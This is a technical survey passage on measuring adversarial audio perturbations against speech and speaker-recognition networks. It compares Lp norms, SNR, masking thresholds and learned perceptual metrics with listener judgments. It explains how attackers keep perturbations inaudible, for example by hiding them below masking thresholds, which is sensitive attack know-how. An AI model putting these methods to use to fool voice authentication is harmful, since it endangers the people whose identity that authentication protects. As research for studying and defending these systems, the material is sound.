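Chang, Ren and colleagues (2024) use a similar double limit in *STAA-Net*, which attacks systems that recognise emotion in speech. They try to change as few samples as possible while keeping every change below ε. Minimising L0 directly is NP-hard, so they write the perturbation as a list of sizes multiplied by a mask of zeros and ones. The L1 norm of the mask is the number of samples that change, and a network can learn to reduce it. With a limit on each change, sparse perturbations need not produce loud clicks. If only one sample in a hundred changes by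 0.002, the perturbation has a hundredth of the energy it would have if every sample changed by that amount.

The search algorithm also affects how the sound changes. Villalba, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Learning to Classify and Detect Adversarial Attacks*, trained a network to tell from a recording which norm, if any, an attacker had limited. For attacks on speaker identification, the network was right 90.7% of the time. It recognised 98.6% of the L0 attacks but mistook 17.6% of the L2 attacks for L1. Their projected gradient descent takes sign steps under every norm, so even its L1 and L2 versions start by changing every sample by the same amount, which may be why the two are hard to tell apart.

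In *AdvEst*, Joshi, Kataria and colleagues (2022) estimated the perturbation and removed the speech before classifying the attack. This step raised the accuracy of identifying both the attack algorithm and its norm from 92.2% to 96.3%. The norms evidently leave different traces, but a network may detect traces that people cannot hear.

### The same norms with different sounds

Lp norms ignore the order and signs of the changes. Suppose four perturbations all change every sample in the example by exactly 0.002:

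- If every change is positive, the whole waveform shifts up slightly, which is inaudible apart from a possible click at the start and end.
- If the sign alternates from sample to sample, the result is a tone at 8,000 Hz.
- If the sign changes every eight samples, the result is a buzz with a pitch of 1,000 Hz.
- If the signs are random, the result is a hiss.

All four perturbations have an L1 norm of 96, an L2 norm of 0.438 and an L∞ norm of 0.002. They also have the same SNR, which depends only on the energies of the speech and the perturbation.

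### From L∞ to L2 and SNR

An L∞ bound also limits the energy. If no sample changes by more than ε, each squared change is at most ε², and the sum of n of them is at most nε². Taking the square root gives

‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε√n

In the example, √48,000 is about 219, so the L2 norm is at most 0.002 · 219 = 0.438.

*Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) writes the SNR as a ratio of L2 norms:

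SNR = 20 · log₁₀(‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂)

*Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) instead takes 10 · log₁₀ of the ratio of average powers. The two formulas give the same value because the number of samples cancels.

The speech has an L2 norm of RMS · √n, or about 10.95 in the example. Dividing by the largest possible norm of the perturbation cancels √n, so

SNR ≥ 20 · log₁₀(RMS / ε)

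A perturbation within the bound has the lowest SNR when it changes every sample by the full ε. In the example, this minimum is 20 · log₁₀(0.05/0.002) = 20 · log₁₀(25), or about 28 dB.

How much higher depends on how many samples change, as the first three rows show. Relative peak loudness compares the largest change with the largest sample of the speech.

| Perturbation | L∞ | L2 | SNR | Relative peak loudness |
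|---|---|---|---|---|
| every sample by 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.438 | 28 dB | −48 dB |
| one sample in 100 by 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.044 | 48 dB | −48 dB |
| one sample by 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 75 dB | −48 dB |
| one sample by 0.438 | 0.438 | 0.438 | 28 dB | −1 dB |

The first and last rows have the same SNR, but the first is a faint hiss and the last is a click almost as large as the speech's peak. SNR alone therefore gives only a very loose limit on the largest change.

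Experiments show a similar spread. *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems* (Jati, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) reports attacks on a system that identifies 251 speakers. The researchers chose ε = 0.002 because it gave an SNR of about 30 dB for the single and repeated sign steps, close to the 28 dB in the example. The Carlini–Wagner attack for L∞ averaged about 30 dB more. The L2 version reached about 75 dB and still reduced the system's accuracy from 94% to zero.

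At an SNR of 75 dB, a perturbation of the example speech would have an RMS of about 0.000009, or 0.3 steps of 16-bit audio. If it were spread evenly over the recording, saving the audio as a 16-bit file would erase most of the perturbation. An attack with such a high SNR may therefore work only on files that store samples more precisely.

### Relative peak loudness

Carlini and Wagner print the formula for relative peak loudness as

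dB(x) = maxᵢ 20 · log₁₀(xᵢ)

dBₓ(δ) = dB(δ) − dB(x)

The first line needs an absolute value, because about half the samples in a recording are negative and have no real logarithm. Leaving them out would give wrong results. A perturbation with the changes 10 and −100 would measure 20 dB instead of 40 dB. With |xᵢ| in place of xᵢ, the measure becomes

dBₓ(δ) = 20 · log₁₀(‖δ‖∞ / ‖x‖∞)

In the example this is at most 20 · log₁₀(0.002/0.5), or about −48 dB. Lower values mean quieter perturbations, whereas a higher SNR does.

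The attacker can also calculate ε from a decibel limit. For a limit of −40 dB, no sample of the example speech may change by more than 0.5 · 10^(−40/20) = 0.005. *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* (2022) attacks a network that rates speech quality, and caps the amplitude of the perturbation in this way to keep its decibel figure within a limit.

The same perturbation can thus have an SNR of 28 dB and a relative peak loudness of −48 dB. The 20 dB between them come from the speech, whose peak is ten times its RMS. The ratio of a signal's peak to its RMS is its crest factor. If Cₓ and C_δ are the crest factors of the speech and the perturbation in decibels, then

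SNR = −dBₓ(δ) − Cₓ + C_δ

When every sample changes by the same amount, the perturbation's peak equals its RMS, so C_δ is zero and the SNR is 48 − 20 + 0 = 28 dB. When only one sample changes, C_δ is about 47 dB, which gives the 75 dB SNR in the table.

A paper that reports only one of the two measures usually omits these crest factors, so readers cannot convert its figures exactly. For example, Carlini and Wagner's average of −31 dB can describe a larger change than an SNR of 28 dB, although the number looks slightly better. On the example speech, −31 dB allows changes of up to 0.014, seven times the bound of 0.002. If every sample changed by that much, the SNR would be only 11 dB.

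Carlini and Wagner compare −31 dB to the difference between a person talking and the background noise of a quiet room. That comparison concerns average sound levels, while their measure uses peaks. The average level of a perturbation at −31 dB can therefore be less than 31 dB below that of the speech.

### Longer and quieter recordings

The table shows the limits for the example, for a recording twice as long, and for a recording half as loud. The L∞ bound is 0.002 in all three cases.

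| | Example | Twice as long | Half as loud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest L2 norm | 0.438 | 0.620 | 0.438 |
| Lowest SNR | 28 dB | 28 dB | 22 dB |
| Highest relative peak loudness | −48 dB | −48 dB | −42 dB |

If each sample can change by at most a fixed amount, doubling a recording's length multiplies the largest possible L2 norm by √2, but the perturbation is no louder at any moment. An L2 norm therefore means little without the length of the recording. Villalba and colleagues make norms comparable between recordings by dividing L1 norms by n, the number of samples, and L2 norms by √n. When every sample changes by 0.002, both results are 0.002 at any length. In general, the divided L1 norm is the average absolute change and the divided L2 norm is the root mean square (RMS) change. Neither can exceed the L∞ norm, which is the largest absolute change to any sample.

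A fixed L2 limit also allows the attacker to put all the energy into a short stretch. If a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.438 lasts only a tenth of a second, its RMS over that time is about 0.011, more than five times what the L∞ bound allows.

Adding audio that the attacker leaves unchanged can also make an SNR look better. If three more seconds of equally loud speech follow the three perturbed seconds, the speech's total energy doubles while the perturbation's energy stays the same. The SNR rises from 28 to 31 dB, although the hiss in the first half sounds the same as before.

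Under a fixed ε, halving the amplitude of the speech lowers the smallest possible SNR by 6 dB, since the perturbation can be as loud as before. Quiet recordings may therefore end up with a more noticeable hiss than loud ones. Halving the amplitude of the finished file x + δ instead halves the Lp norms of the perturbation, but the SNR and the relative peak loudness stay the same because the speech and the perturbation are scaled equally.

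But SNR counts a change of volume as distortion if only the changed recording gets quieter. If an attacker only halved every sample, δ would be −0.5x and the SNR only 6 dB, although a listener would hear the same clean speech at a lower volume. *A Survey of Advancing Audio Super-Resolution and Bandwidth Extension* (2026) describes a variant, the scale-invariant signal-to-distortion ratio, that removes this effect by finding the volume at which the two recordings match best. If only the volume has changed, no distortion remains after this matching, so the ratio is infinite.

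### Pauses between words

An L∞ bound allows the same maximum change to every sample, whether it falls in a loud vowel or a nearly silent pause between phrases. *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025) notes that equally large perturbations can differ in audibility because other sounds may mask them. A hiss is therefore easier to hear in a pause, where there is little to mask it.

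Suppose one of the three seconds is a pause with background noise at an RMS of 0.001. For the whole recording to keep its RMS of 0.05, the other two seconds must have an RMS of about 0.061. The perturbation, a random hiss that changes every sample by 0.002, raises the sound level by less than 0.01 dB during the speech but by 7 dB during the pause, where its RMS is twice that of the background noise. A listener with headphones could easily notice the difference.

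Removing the hiss from the pause may be the most audible improvement available to the attacker, but it raises the SNR only from 28.0 to 29.7 dB because the pause contains just a third of the perturbation's energy.

Segmental SNR responds more strongly. It divides the recording into K short segments, computes the SNR of each in decibels and takes the average:

SNRseg = (SNR₁ + SNR₂ + … + SNR_K) / K

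*Dompteur* (Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues, 2021) uses segments of 16 milliseconds, or 256 samples at 16 kHz. *Towards Environmental Preference Based Speech Enhancement For Individualised Multi-Modal Hearing Aids* (2024) gives a typical range of 15 to 20 milliseconds.

If the levels are steady within the two parts of the example, each speech segment has an SNR of about 29.7 dB and each pause segment one of −6 dB. The average is

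(2 · 29.7 − 6) / 3 = 17.8 dB

about 10 dB below the ordinary SNR. The negative value means that the perturbation has more energy than the original sound in those segments.

Very quiet segments can distort segmental SNR. If the background noise in the pause were ten times weaker, at 0.0001, the result would fall from 17.8 to 11.1 dB, although the hiss would probably sound much the same. A perturbed segment scores minus infinity if the original is digital silence, which has no energy, and a segment without perturbation scores plus infinity. Software has to skip such segments or cap their values, and the reported figure depends on how it does so.

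Loud segments can have the opposite effect. Eisenhofer and colleagues attacked an undefended speech-to-text system and measured an average segmental SNR of 5.8 dB with speech and 23.3 dB with music. They attribute the higher value to music's wider range of energy. The perturbations were similar in absolute size, and the music sounded about as distorted as the other recordings.

Their main result also shows why a decibel figure needs a reference. They report that their defence forces attackers to add 24.33 dB of perturbation on average. Segmental SNR is 8.71 dB for an attack on the undefended system that hides its perturbation below the hearing threshold, and −15.62 dB for attacks on a strongly defended system. The 24.33 dB is the difference between these values, so it compares two perturbations, while the −15.62 dB compares the perturbation with the speech. Only two of the 50 attacks on that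 defended system succeeded, so the average comes from very few recordings.

### Why papers still use these measures

Anyone with the original and changed files can compute a norm or an SNR in a few lines of code and get the published result. A listening test needs participants, equipment and a carefully worded question, and its result can vary with all three. To make its figures reproducible, a paper has to state the scale of the samples and the length of the recording with a norm, and the formula with a decibel figure.

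Some of these measures are also easier to minimise than others. The squared L2 norm has a simple gradient, 2δ, so every step reduces each change in proportion to its size. The L∞ norm is harder to minimise because it depends only on the largest change. A step that reduces this change doesn't limit the others, and one of them may be the largest at the next step. Carlini and Wagner found that the optimiser often oscillated without converging. They therefore minimised the squared L2 norm under a cap on relative peak loudness and lowered the cap until they found no further solution. An attacker who only has to stay within a fixed L∞ bound avoids this problem, because clipping the change in each sample enforces the bound.

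A norm can also set a hard limit on the perturbation while another measure accounts for human hearing. *SafeSpeech* (2025) perturbs recordings to protect them against voice cloning. It keeps an Lp limit and adds a measure of speech intelligibility to the loss, because a limit on sample values cannot fully represent human perception.

The strongest reason to keep the norms is that they make mathematical proofs possible. All perturbations within an L∞ bound form an n-dimensional cube, and those within an L2 bound form a ball. For a linear system, one can calculate exactly how far the score can move within either shape, as in the three-sample example. No comparable calculation exists for the set of all changes that leave a recording sounding the same to a listener, because nobody has an exact description of that set.

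A proof for one norm can also apply to another, though not equally well in both directions. In the example, every perturbation within the L∞ bound of 0.002 has an L2 norm of at most 0.438, so a proof that the label cannot change within an L2 distance of 0.438 also covers the L∞ bound. A proof for the L∞ bound, however, covers L2 distances only up to 0.002, about 219 times less, because an attacker with a larger L2 limit could put the entire change into one sample and exceed the L∞ bound.

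## How can a distance take hearing into account?

Research on hearing offers ways to estimate which changes listeners would miss. One is the masking threshold, the level below which people cannot hear a sound because a louder sound close to it in frequency or time covers it. An attacker can calculate this threshold for a recording and try to keep the perturbation below it. Another is a function that takes the changed recording, usually with the original, and returns one number that rates how good it sounds or how similar it sounds to the original.

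### Calculating a masking threshold

*Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) sets out the calculation for attacks on a speech-to-text system. The calculation covers masking by sounds close in frequency.

1. **Short-time spectrum.** The software cuts the recording into windows of 2,048 samples and starts a new one every 512 samples. At 16 kHz, that is a window of 128 milliseconds every 32 milliseconds. A Fourier transform splits each window into 1,025 frequency bins about 8 Hz apart. A window and a bin together make one cell.
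2. **Levels.** The software converts the energy in each cell to decibels and shifts the scale so that the loudest cell is at 96 dB.
3. **Maskers.** A bin counts as a masker if it is louder than the bins on either side, audible in silence, and the loudest within half a Bark. The Bark scale divides the range from 20 Hz to 16 kHz into 24 bands, chosen so that masking works in much the same way in each.
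4. **Spreading.** Each masker covers quieter sounds at its own frequency and, to a lesser degree, at neighbouring frequencies.
5. **Total.** The software adds up the energies of all these individual thresholds and of the threshold in quiet, the faintest level that people can hear in silence.

The fourth step has a formula. A masker with level P at position b on the Bark scale hides sounds at its own frequency up to

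P − 6.025 − 0.275b

Towards lower frequencies, this limit falls by 27 dB per Bark. Towards higher frequencies, it falls by 27 − 0.37 · max(P − 40, 0) dB per Bark, so loud sounds mask further upwards than quiet ones. A frequency of 1,000 Hz is at about 8.5 Bark, which gives these thresholds:

| Frequency | Masker of 80 dB at 1,000 Hz | Masker of 50 dB at 1,000 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| 850 Hz (one Bark below) | 45 dB | 15 dB |
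| 1,000 Hz | 72 dB | 42 dB |
| 1,170 Hz (one Bark above) | 59 dB | 18 dB |

An added sound of 55 dB would thus be inaudible at 1,170 Hz under the louder masker but audible at 850 Hz, a difference that an L∞ bound does not take into account.

The 96 dB in the second step is an assumption about playback, because a file does not determine how loudly someone will play it. If a listener turns the volume down by 30 dB, the masker falls from 80 to 50 dB and the added sound at 1,170 Hz falls from 55 to 25 dB, but the threshold at that frequency falls further, from 59 to 18 dB. According to the formula, a perturbation hidden at high volume can therefore become audible at a lower one.

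Qin and colleagues are also cautious in treating every masker as a tone. Noise-like sounds mask more strongly than pure tones, so this choice keeps the threshold low. The long windows, however, may make the threshold too high. If a vowel begins in the middle of a window, the calculation can count a perturbation as masked even though it comes several hundredths of a second before the vowel.

### The penalty above the threshold

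Let P_δ(k) be the level of the perturbation in frequency bin k, on the same scale as the speech, and θ(k) the masking threshold there. For each window, the penalty is the average over all bins of

max(P_δ(k) − θ(k), 0)

A perturbation below the threshold adds nothing to the penalty, however much energy it has. In the example, a perturbation of 65 dB at 1,170 Hz exceeds the threshold by 6 dB and adds 6 to the sum. Because the penalty is an average over all bins, one bin that exceeds its threshold by 30 dB adds only about 0.03 to the result if the other 1,024 bins stay below theirs. A perturbation with a low penalty can therefore still contain a faint but audible whistle.

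Qin and colleagues' software compares energies instead of the decibels in this formula, because logarithms made the optimisation unstable. A 10 dB excess over a 60 dB threshold then counts a thousand times as much as the same excess over a 30 dB threshold, so the optimiser mainly reduces the excess in the loud parts of the spectrum.

The attacker minimises the network's loss plus α times the masking penalty, which is the penalty problem again with α as the weight. Starting with this objective worked poorly, because it is hard to push a large perturbation below the threshold while also deceiving the network. Qin and colleagues therefore begin with an ordinary attack under an L∞ bound that shrinks after each success, then remove the bound and add the penalty. The weight α starts at 0.05. Every 20 steps it rises by a fifth if the attack is succeeding, and every 50 steps it falls by a fifth if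 the attack is failing. All 1,000 of their examples produced the chosen sentence, and listeners noticed the changes much less often than they did with Carlini and Wagner's attack.

The threshold can also control the search directly. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* attacks software that removes noise from speech. It multiplies the gradient step in each cell by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on how far the perturbation there is below the threshold. Unlike the penalty, this factor doesn't bring a perturbation back down once it has exceeded the threshold. An L2 bound limits the perturbation's total energy.

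The attack also allows a tolerance above the threshold, and much of its success depended on this tolerance. Against one network, a tolerance of 20 dB gave a word error rate of 23% relative to the attacker's sentence. With no tolerance, the attack failed, with an error rate of 134%. The rate can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors.

### Masking against speaker recognition

In *Inaudible Adversarial Perturbations for Targeted Attack in Speaker Recognition*, Wang, Guo and Xie (2020) applied the same threshold and two stages to an x-vector system they trained on Aishell-1, a collection of Mandarin speech from 400 speakers. The system had an EER of 4.27%, and the attacker knew the whole network. Ten men and ten women supplied 100 recordings each, and another ten men and ten women were the target speakers. Before the attack, the system identified about 96% of the men's and 98% of the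 women's recordings correctly and attributed none to the assigned targets.

| Source and target | After the L∞ stage | After the masking stage |
|---|---|---|
| Man as another man | 72.6% | 98.5% |
| Man as a woman | 73.8% | 97.6% |
| Woman as a man | 73.3% | 96.7% |
| Woman as another woman | 71.3% | 93.8% |
| Music as a man | 77.0% | 91.5% |

The last row comes from 1,000 six-second excerpts of classical music. These excerpts have no source speaker, but the definition still applies, with the music as x.

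The table does not show that a masking limit is easier to satisfy than a norm bound. The masking stage starts from the perturbation that the L∞ stage found and takes up to 1,000 more steps without the bound. The L∞ stage also multiplies its bound by 0.8 after every success, so many of its failures may come from a bound that had become too tight. White-box attacks with a fixed bound often do much better, as the AS2T results showed. A fair comparison would give both attacks the same number of steps and make their perturbations equally audible.

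The perturbations from the masking stage had more energy, and the L∞ stage scored slightly better on both SNR and PESQ, a standard measure of speech quality. But when Wang and colleagues played 20 pairs to 30 people and asked which version was more like the original, the listeners chose the masking version in 68.67% of cases and the L∞ version in 11.33%, and had no preference in the rest. This supports the idea that placement matters more than energy. Because the listeners only judged which version was closer to the original, the test does not show whether they would have noticed the perturbation at all.

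### A simpler energy mask

*An Effective Energy Mask-Based Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Misclassification in Speaker Recognition* (Park and Kim, 2026) uses a much simpler rule for where a perturbation may go. The attacker computes the energy of the speech in each time-frequency cell, leaves out the top 5% and takes the highest remaining value as the peak. Cells more than 20 dB below this peak, which have less than a hundredth of its energy, must stay unchanged. In all other cells, the attacker takes the usual sign step.

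According to the paper's conclusion, the method changes low-energy regions of the mel spectrum, but the introduction, formulas and algorithm all restrict the perturbation to high-energy cells. The high-energy version also makes more sense for hearing, since loud speech can mask a perturbation that could be heard in a quiet gap.

The rule only approximates a masking threshold. It does not account for the spread of masking across frequencies or for the threshold in quiet, and it limits where the perturbation may go but not how loud it may be. Suppose the peak is the 80 dB masker at 1,000 Hz, and the speech at 1,170 Hz is at 40 dB. A perturbation of up to 59 dB would be inaudible there, but the rule forbids any change because 40 dB is below the cutoff of 60 dB. If the speech there were at 62 dB, the rule would allow changes, and only the general bound ε would limit their size.

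Park and Kim tested evasion attacks on three networks, using speech from audiobooks and assuming the attacker had full knowledge of each network. The table gives the EER for each network, and the PESQ and SNR for the attack on ResNet34-L. A higher EER means a more effective attack, and a higher PESQ or SNR means less distortion.

| Attack | ResNet34-L | ResNet34-V | ECAPA-TDNN | PESQ | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
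| None | 0.25% | 0.01% | 6.38% | – | – |
| Single sign step | 41.67% | 41.67% | 43.16% | 2.61 | 27.6 dB |
| Repeated sign steps | 42.12% | 42.29% | 42.36% | 3.24 | 33.5 dB |
| Repeated, with momentum | 42.78% | 40.40% | 42.29% | 3.69 | 34.9 dB |
| Projected gradient descent | 43.48% | 40.06% | 41.66% | 2.84 | 29.9 dB |
| Energy mask, single step | 42.62% | 42.62% | 43.37% | 3.68 | 34.0 dB |
| Energy mask, repeated | 44.04% | 42.64% | 42.37% | 3.77 | 38.1 dB |

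All the attacks bring the EER to between 40% and 44%, so the mask makes little difference to their effectiveness. It improves sound quality, but partly because it leaves many cells unchanged, which reduces the perturbation's energy. At nearly the same SNR, the single masked step has a PESQ of 3.68 and the repeated sign steps 3.24, which suggests that the placement of the perturbation also helps. But the attack with momentum, a running average of past gradients, reaches 3.69 without a mask. Park and Kim report no listening test.

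### Measures that return one number

PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality) is a telecommunications standard for comparing speech before and after it has passed through a telephone network. It models how loud each frequency band sounds in both recordings and turns the differences into a score. The designers fitted this model to listening tests. *FoolHD* (Shamsabadi, Teixeira and colleagues, 2020) gives the scale as 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent).

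PESQ is not differentiable, so an attacker cannot follow its gradient towards a better-sounding perturbation. Some researchers train a network to imitate PESQ and differentiate the network instead. According to *CDPAM* (2021), which proposes another learned measure, these imitations cannot always be optimised and may fail on kinds of distortion absent from their training.

**The learned just-noticeable-difference distance** avoids this difficulty because it is a neural network. Manocha, Finkelstein and colleagues (2020), in *A Differentiable Perceptual Audio Metric Learned from Just Noticeable Differences*, played people pairs of speech recordings and asked whether the two were exactly the same. One recording in each pair had added noise, echo, compression, clicks or similar damage. After each answer, the software estimated the weakest damage the listener would notice and set the damage in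 the next pair close to that level, where the answer was hardest to predict. The experiment produced about 55,000 judgments.

The network converts each recording into features at several layers. If F_l(x) are the features of x at layer l, the distance is

D(x, x′) = Σ_l ‖w_l ⊙ (F_l(x) − F_l(x′))‖₁ / (T_l · C_l)

The weights w_l represent how much each kind of feature matters to listeners, ⊙ multiplies corresponding entries, and T_l · C_l is the number of features in the layer. For example, if there is one layer, the two recordings have features (2, 5) and (3, 1), and the weights are 1 and 0.1, then the distance is (1 · 1 + 0.1 · 4)/2 = 0.7. A small second network uses D to predict whether a person would answer "different", and training adjusts both networks to match people's judgments.

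Shamsabadi and colleagues used this distance and PESQ only to evaluate FoolHD, their attack on an x-vector system with 250 speakers. FoolHD itself minimises a different quantity. For each short window, it takes the mel-frequency cepstral coefficients of the original and the changed recording and subtracts their cosine similarity from 1. In the results for untargeted attacks, the sign steps had an L∞ bound of 0.004:

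| Attack | Success | Learned distance | PESQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sign step | 63.6% | 1.29 | 3.21 |
| Repeated sign steps | 100% | 1.05 | 3.36 |
| FoolHD | 99.6% | 0.97 | 4.37 |
| FoolHD with squared sample error | 99.9% | 2.93 | 1.44 |

FoolHD is a full point better than the repeated sign steps on PESQ, but only 0.08 better on the learned distance, a small difference beside standard deviations of about 0.8. Someone who set a bound with one of these measures could therefore reach a different conclusion with the other.

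The weights of the two loss terms may explain much of the result in the last row, which would make it weaker evidence against measuring changes by their samples than it appears. Shamsabadi and colleagues add the distance term to the attack loss without scaling either. For speech with an RMS of 0.05, a perturbation as loud as the speech has a mean squared error of only 0.0025, so this distance term would hardly restrain the attack.

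SMACK replaces the human listener with NISQA, a neural network trained on people's ratings of speech quality. NISQA takes only the changed recording as input. An attacker who has the network can in principle differentiate it, though SMACK did not need to. Duan and colleagues note that NISQA's training data contained speech with noise and environmental sounds, and suspect that it may therefore be less reliable for altered pitch and rhythm.

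**qDev** is a regression on human ratings, originally trained on music. It uses differences in auditory features such as pitch and rhythm to predict how strongly people will perceive a deviation. *MAIA* (2025), another attack on music systems, raises the concern that an attack built on such ratings may not generalise well.

**The speech-regression score** applies qDev's procedure to speech. Duan and colleagues made 90 altered clips with noise, changed pitch or rhythm, or environmental sounds. Thirty students compared each clip with its original and rated how similar the speakers sounded, from 1 to 7. The ratings therefore measure similarity, although Duan and colleagues call the result a quality score. A clear recording can sound unlike its original.

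A random forest then learned to predict the ratings. It consists of many decision trees, each of which applies a series of tests, such as whether the pitch has changed by more than a certain amount, to reach a fixed value. The forest's prediction is the average of these values. A slight change to the recording usually leaves every test result the same, so the prediction stays constant until a change crosses a threshold, and then it jumps. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and doesn't show the attacker how to adjust the recording, so Duan and colleagues had to try out settings on a grid.

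| Measure | Input | Fitted to | Differentiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| PESQ | both recordings | listening tests for telephony | no |
| Learned distance | both recordings | about 55,000 same-or-different judgments of speech | yes |
| NISQA | changed recording only | quality ratings of speech | yes, in principle |
| qDev | features of both recordings | ratings of altered music | no |
| Speech-regression score | features of both recordings | ratings of 90 altered speech clips | no |

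### Are these measures distances?

In mathematics, a distance, or metric, has to meet three conditions:

- D(x, x′) is zero only if x and x′ are identical.
- D(x, x′) = D(x′, x), which is called symmetry.
- D(x, x″) ≤ D(x, x′) + D(x′, x″), the triangle inequality, so a detour is never shorter than the direct way.

The L1, L2 and L∞ norms of x′ − x meet all three conditions, but the masking penalty meets none of them. The penalty is zero for every perturbation below the threshold, and it can change when the two recordings are swapped, because the threshold comes from the original. If the original is nearly silent and the changed recording contains an 80 dB tone at 1,000 Hz, the threshold in quiet at that frequency is about 3 dB, so the tone exceeds it by 77 dB. If the recording with the tone is the original instead, its threshold is 72 dB, and the perturbation that removes the tone exceeds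 it by only 8 dB.

The triangle inequality fails because inaudible changes can add up to an audible one. If the threshold in a cell is 60 dB, a perturbation of 55 dB has no penalty. Adding the same perturbation again has no penalty either, if the threshold has hardly moved. But the two together have twice the amplitude, which raises the level by 6 dB to 61 dB, above the threshold.

The learned distance is closer to a metric. It applies an ordinary norm to differences between features, so it is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality. However, it could be zero for two different recordings if their weighted features are the same. The same is true of the L2 distance between feature vectors that *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* uses directly as D in a bound D ≤ ε.

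FoolHD's cosine term is symmetric but fails the other two conditions. It is zero for any two vectors that point the same way, even if one is longer. It also violates the triangle inequality. For vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, it is 0.29 between each adjacent pair but 1 between the first and last, which is more than the other two distances combined.

PESQ gives higher scores to better recordings, so it must be reversed to serve as a distance, for example by subtracting the score from its highest value. Even then it is not symmetric, because it penalises added sounds more heavily than missing ones, and nothing in its design guarantees the triangle inequality. The speech-regression score must also be reversed. Its trees can give many different recordings the same score, and an unchanged recording may not get a perfect 7.

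NISQA rates one recording at a time, so it is not itself a distance between two recordings. The absolute difference between the ratings of x and x′ is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, but it is zero for any two recordings with equal ratings, even if one is a clean recording of Ana and the other a clean recording of Ben.

A distance that fails the first condition is often useful, since a measure of hearing should not count changes that nobody hears. Manocha and colleagues trained their network to be insensitive to short delays by adding a quarter of a second of silence to some recordings. However, a small D then no longer limits how much the samples change. Delaying a 200 Hz tone by half its period can change a sample by as much as 1, as we saw earlier, so a proof for a small L∞ bound would not cover this delay even though D would be small.

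Losing symmetry matters less, because the definition of an adversarial example always compares the changed recording with the original. Authors only have to keep the order of the two recordings fixed.

Without the triangle inequality, however, distances cannot be added. Suppose the attacker's file is 0.3 from the original, and a compressed copy is 0.2 from the attacker's file. A metric guarantees that the copy is at most 0.5 from the original, but without the triangle inequality it could be any distance away. Similarly, if a system's label cannot change within 0.5 of x, a metric guarantees that it cannot change within 0.3 of any recording that is 0.2 from x. Without the triangle inequality, the proof for x does not give this guarantee for nearby recordings.

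Human hearing doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality either if "no audible difference" counts as a distance of zero, since many inaudible changes can add up to an audible one. The learned distance can avoid this conflict by giving inaudible changes a small positive value and using a cutoff to determine when a person would notice.

### Deceiving the quality model

A neural quality model can itself have adversarial examples. *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* attacks DNSMOS P.835, a network that, like NISQA, rates a recording without comparing it to the original. DNSMOS P.835 gives separate scores from 1 to 5 for the speech, the background noise and the overall quality. The attack pushes scores above 3 towards 1 and all others towards 5, while keeping the perturbation's peak at least 30 dB below that of the recording. In one example, the three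 scores fell from 4.06, 4.16 and 3.73 to about 1 each, with a perturbation at −36 dB.

Thirty-five people listened to 30 pairs of recordings, 21 with a perturbation and nine identical, and said whether they heard a difference. For every pair, at least 25 listeners said the recordings were identical. The network's output therefore indicated a sharp drop in quality that most listeners did not notice.

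The reverse error would be more serious for an attack on speaker recognition. If a quality model serves as D, the attacker's optimiser may find a plainly audible perturbation that still gets a high rating. The attack on DNSMOS also targeted high scores for noisy recordings, but the paper gives no separate success rate for this. The risk is probably greatest when the attacker can change every sample and differentiate the quality model. SMACK can change only prosody, which leaves less room for such errors but does not rule them out.

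Training a new version of DNSMOS on perturbed recordings with their original scores cut the average error by more than half on recordings not used in training. However, the test perturbations were made against the old version. An attacker would make new ones against the retrained network, and the paper does not test how well that network withstands them.

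## Which distances agree with what listeners report?

Only listening tests can show whether a distance matches human hearing. Researchers have run many of these tests but asked listeners different questions, and the same perturbation can score well on one question and badly on another.

### Three meanings of "imperceptible"

A paper that calls a perturbation imperceptible may mean any of three things:

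- Listeners who hear both x and x + δ notice no difference.
- Listeners find that x + δ sounds natural, without noise or distortion.
- Listeners still hear the voice of the person who recorded x.

People will hear a faint hiss in a recording of Ana but still recognise her. If software raises her pitch by several semitones without adding noise, the recording may sound natural but no longer like her. Only an inaudible perturbation is sure to preserve both the sound quality and the speaker's perceived identity.

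Kreuk and colleagues' definition requires that people hear no difference, while FakeBob's requires only that they still recognise the source speaker.

### Ratings of speaker similarity

Duan and colleagues compared six measures with ratings from their 30 students, who scored 90 altered clips from 1 to 7 for how similar the speaker sounded to the original. The clips came from 30 speech recordings of 5 to 15 seconds. Thirty clips had noise at SNRs from 0 to 30 dB, 30 had environmental sounds, and 30 had altered pitch or rhythm. The clips imitate the kinds of changes attackers make, but the noise was random and not designed to fool any network.

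The table gives Spearman's coefficient, which compares two rankings. It is 1 if the rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. An ideal norm would score −1 here, because larger changes should get lower ratings.

| Measure | Noise | Environmental sounds | Pitch or rhythm | All clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | −0.93 | −0.28 | −0.10 | −0.37 |
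| L∞ norm | −0.92 | −0.48 | −0.01 | −0.46 |
| SNR | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Harmonics-to-noise ratio | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| NISQA | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Speech-regression score | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

For noise, the two norms agree with listeners better than any other measure, including the score that Duan and colleagues designed to match listeners' judgments. For altered pitch and rhythm, the norms show no detectable agreement. Two unrelated rankings of 30 clips give a coefficient beyond ±0.36 about one time in twenty, so the norms' −0.10 and −0.01 are indistinguishable from zero. The difference between −0.93 and −0.92 is also too small to be meaningful.

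The low value for SNR with noise is puzzling. SNR and the L2 norm both depend on the energy of the noise, and SNR also depends on the energy of the speech. For their rankings to differ this much, the speech recordings would have to vary in loudness about as widely as the SNR itself, which covered 30 dB. Duan and colleagues report that the average rating of noisy clips rose steadily with SNR, but individual ratings could still have varied widely at each SNR.

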